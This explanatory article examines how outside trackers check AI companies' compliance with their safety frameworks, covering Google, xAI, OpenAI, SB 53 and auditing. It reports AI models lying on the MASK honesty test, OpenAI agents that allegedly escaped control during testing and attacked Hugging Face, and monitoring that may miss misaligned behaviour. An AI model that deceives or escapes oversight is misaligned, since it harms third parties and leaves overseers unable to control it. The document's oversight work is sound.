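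The project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. After a further question, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations", which it said supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean that Google cited tests of the older model during that week.

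The inference is plausible, but the score alone can't establish it. Deep Think spends more computation on each answer than Gemini 3 Pro normally does, so part of the gap could come from the mode. A fairer comparison would use the previous version of Deep Think. The dates are consistent with either a new model or an improved mode that happened to launch a week before a new model.

The rule Gallagher quotes covers any update that materially improves performance, so it could require new evaluations even if the weights were the same. But the quoted words concern running evaluations, not publishing them, and Google said in its second answer that it had run some. Outsiders have no dates, methods or results to test that claim against, so the finding is "cannot be checked".

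A tracker could still have recorded useful evidence that week by capturing Google's announcement on 12 February, logging the absence of a new model card each day, and saving Deep Think's answers to a fixed set of questions to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's later. Similar answers would have supported, but not proved, the claim that both used the same model.

### xAI and the 50% limit

xAI's rule has a number in it. The company published a full risk management framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models state things they appear to know are false. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. By Gallagher's account, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

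Gallagher answers that a coding model may pose a greater risk of loss of control, because people let it take actions on their behalf. That is a good argument for applying the limit to coding models, but it doesn't settle whether xAI had promised to. If the August text applies the limit to all models, the finding is "not followed". If it applies the limit only to general-purpose assistants, xAI has a defence. Until a tracker has stored the clause next to the model card, "disputed" is the safer entry.

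Gallagher also writes that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, which put it narrowly under the limit. That figure is almost certainly a dishonesty rate, because xAI's limit is on how often a model lies. An honesty rate of 49% would not show whether the model had met the limit, because some answers on MASK are evasive and count as neither honest nor lies. The tracker should copy the name of the measure from xAI's model card along with the number.

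A lying rate of 49% only narrowly meets a 50% limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by about three points either way, so the model's true rate could be above the limit. A rule based on a single test score needs to state how many questions to ask and what to do about results this close.

The table grades the factual claims and the alleged breaches separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
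|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal monitoring was not adequate for a Safeguards Report | OpenAI's own admission | B2 |
| OpenAI broke its framework | The Midas Project's reading, which OpenAI disputes | C3 |
| The updated Deep Think ran on a new model | Inference from dates and scores | C3 |
| Google skipped a required evaluation | No evidence that outsiders can check | C6 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded 50% on MASK | The Midas Project's account, which xAI's reply does not dispute | C2 |
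| xAI broke its framework | The Midas Project's reading, which xAI disputes | C3 |

OpenAI gets a B for its admission because it had no reason to invent a weakness, although it would get a C for a claim that it had complied. The Midas Project gets a C as a source on compliance because it campaigns on this subject and probably mislabelled the Grok 4.1 figure, although OpenAI's documents support the group's main facts in the first case.

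### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so it covers the two releases from February 2026 but not xAI's from August 2025. It requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance, so a company that misleads a tracker about its compliance could violate the law.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act. The main duties differ in who gets to see the information:

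| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice, for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A public report by the release date, with a summary of the risk assessments | A full report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary only where it would help assess or reduce risks |
| Changed framework | The new text and the reasons, in public, within 30 days of a material change | The new text to the AI Office within five business days of its confirmation |
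| What can stay confidential | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The full reports, and sensitive details in any public summary |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but is due to take effect only on 1 January 2027. A tracker should store the text of these laws as well as the companies' policies, because legislators can change them. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

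A later allegation against OpenAI shows that missing documentation can raise legal questions. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits the company to assess each new model in four categories and assign a risk tier from one to three in each. One category is loss of control, which includes the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Midas Project found no risk tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and alleged three violations.

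OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. According to The Midas Project, that framework has no loss-of-control category, so the evaluations OpenAI did publish may not fill the gap. A reader can easily confirm from the system cards that the tiers are missing there, but not whether OpenAI assigned them. A tracker should therefore ask OpenAI whether and when it assigned them, and where it published the summary that SB 53 requires.

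The same article also raises the question of whether OpenAI followed its own rules when it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The rating and release do not show that OpenAI broke this promise, because it may have specified the safeguards first or revised the rule. A tracker could look for a dated description of those safeguards and for any version of the framework later than April 2025.

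SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers too small to deter a company valued at $730 billion. Public findings could cost a company more than the fine if customers or investors act on them, but none of the three cases shows either group doing so.

### Deciding which changes a company must disclose

Laws and codes often attach duties to a "material" or "substantial" change without defining it by what the model does. The EU has an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training of a model and barely covers changes to filters or routing. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger instead, each with its own duty.

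| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Run a full new evaluation | The 2026 Deep Think update |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation | A lasting change in answers under one identifier |
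| Component | Any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change publicly within a fixed period | Anthropic's replacement of a Fable 5 safeguard |

The component trigger would close the widest gap, since it covers changes that don't alter the model's weights, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to enforce, because only the company knows when it has edited a system prompt. The drift trigger partly makes up for this. If a tracker detects a lasting change in behaviour and the company has logged nothing, the tracker can ask the company about that specific change.

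Abraham and Bucknall do not settle how large a shift should count, and they acknowledge that companies could game any threshold. A developer that knows the reference questions can keep its model's answers to them stable while the model changes in other ways. Changing the questions regularly, or letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones, would make this harder but not impossible.

A company could also divide one large change into several small ones. Suppose a rule requires a new evaluation when a model gains five points on a benchmark, and the company releases four updates that each add four points. If the rule compares each update with the one before, the model gains 16 points without a new evaluation. If the rule compares each update with the last version that had a full evaluation, the second update requires a new one because the gain has reached eight points. Regulators would need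 to specify the last fully evaluated version as the baseline.

### From individual findings to company grades

Assessments of whole companies depend on this kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in its July 2026 index:

| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Grade for its safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
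| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI's grade fell from the C+ it received in the previous edition, but it missed the 2.3 needed for another C+ by only 0.02. The score averages seven reviewers' grades across six categories, so OpenAI could have kept its C+ if one reviewer had graded it a full letter higher in one category. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. The scores are therefore better than the letter grades for tracking a company over time.

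The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally.

A tracker can check this finding one company at a time, since it covers four different sets of documents and evidence about one company's pledge does not apply to another's. Comparing versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy supports the finding. OpenAI's 2025 framework still includes a promise to halt development at Critical levels, so the tracker would need to compare that text with the older version and any later statements to see what became weaker.

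The index and the critics in the OpenAI case are not fully independent of each other. Sneha Revanur, one of the index's seven reviewers, founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework. A tracker shouldn't count Encode's criticism and a low mark from the index as two separate confirmations, though this connection is no reason to dismiss the grades.

### Whether exposing broken promises discourages new ones

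Some people who follow these policies worry that publicising violations punishes the wrong companies. A company that makes ten specific promises and breaks two will attract more criticism than one that promises nothing, although the first may well be safer. Companies could learn to write vague policies that nobody can accuse them of breaking.

xAI's case shows that the worry is reasonable. The company could miss a 50% limit only because it had published one. A developer that had promised "appropriate honesty testing" could have released the same model without giving anyone a number to check.

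One reply is to present the results in a table that lists the same desirable practices for every company and marks each one "no commitment", "committed", "followed" or "not followed". If "no commitment" ranks lowest, a company gains by making a promise even if it may later break it. The institute's index works somewhat like this. xAI got a D for its framework, while DeepSeek, which has not published one, got an F.

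The table also needs to record how specific each commitment is, because otherwise a vague promise would earn the same credit as a firm one. SB 53 doesn't remove the incentive to be vague, since the largest developers still choose most of what their frameworks contain.

Some frameworks leave so much to the company's discretion that compliance means little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining which actions the policy demands, encourages, allows or refuses. For example, OpenAI's leaders can reject the safeguards that the company's Safety Advisory Group recommends, release the model, and still be following the framework. A tracker that records a rule as "followed" should therefore make clear that this doesn't mean the model is safe.

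### Models and evidence that outsiders never see

The three Midas cases all began with a public release. But a company can use a model internally for months without giving it a public identifier, a system card or a changelog entry. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. None of the methods for tracking names, pages or API responses would detect a model used only internally.

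Internal models can still affect people outside the company. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI had removed or omitted safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

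The California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on 15 November in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The cover of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The office had opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The office says OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but mostly supplied public material and redacted messages and refused to give details of all the incidents. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they show how much more a state can demand than a tracker can.

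SB 53 covers internal use of models, but most of the reporting on it isn't public. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A tracker can record this requirement but can't read the summaries to check them.

Withheld evidence can also make a company's published account misleading, even to a careful reader. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples missing from the public report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

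### What auditors with inside access could add

Auditors given access inside a company could examine some of this evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes that independent auditors use secure access to non-public information to check developers' safety claims. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

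An auditor and an outside tracker would do different parts of the job:

| | Outside tracker | Auditor with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public pages and API answers | Internal records, staff and unreleased models |
| Who can check the work | Anyone with the same captures | Mostly the company and other auditors |
| Coverage | Many companies, continuously | Usually one company at a time |
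| Main weakness | Cannot see inside | Depends on access, and often on the company's money |

Inside access would help most with the Google case. An auditor could look up which weights Deep Think used on 12 February and when Google ran the additional evaluations, which would probably settle both questions in a day. In the OpenAI case, an auditor could examine the evidence on long-range autonomy but would still have to decide what the framework's wording required. The xAI case needs no inside access, because the score and the limit are public.

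Auditing also can't make a weak rule stronger. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework it wrote for SB 53, because that framework is easy to satisfy. Financial auditing avoids this problem because companies don't write their own accounting standards. In the United States, an independent board writes them, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

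Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher quotes as a critic of prescriptive laws, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. Gallagher largely agrees but favours a different solution, in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private bodies to work out the technical tests. Those bodies would still need a dated record of which model each company released and which rules applied to it that day.
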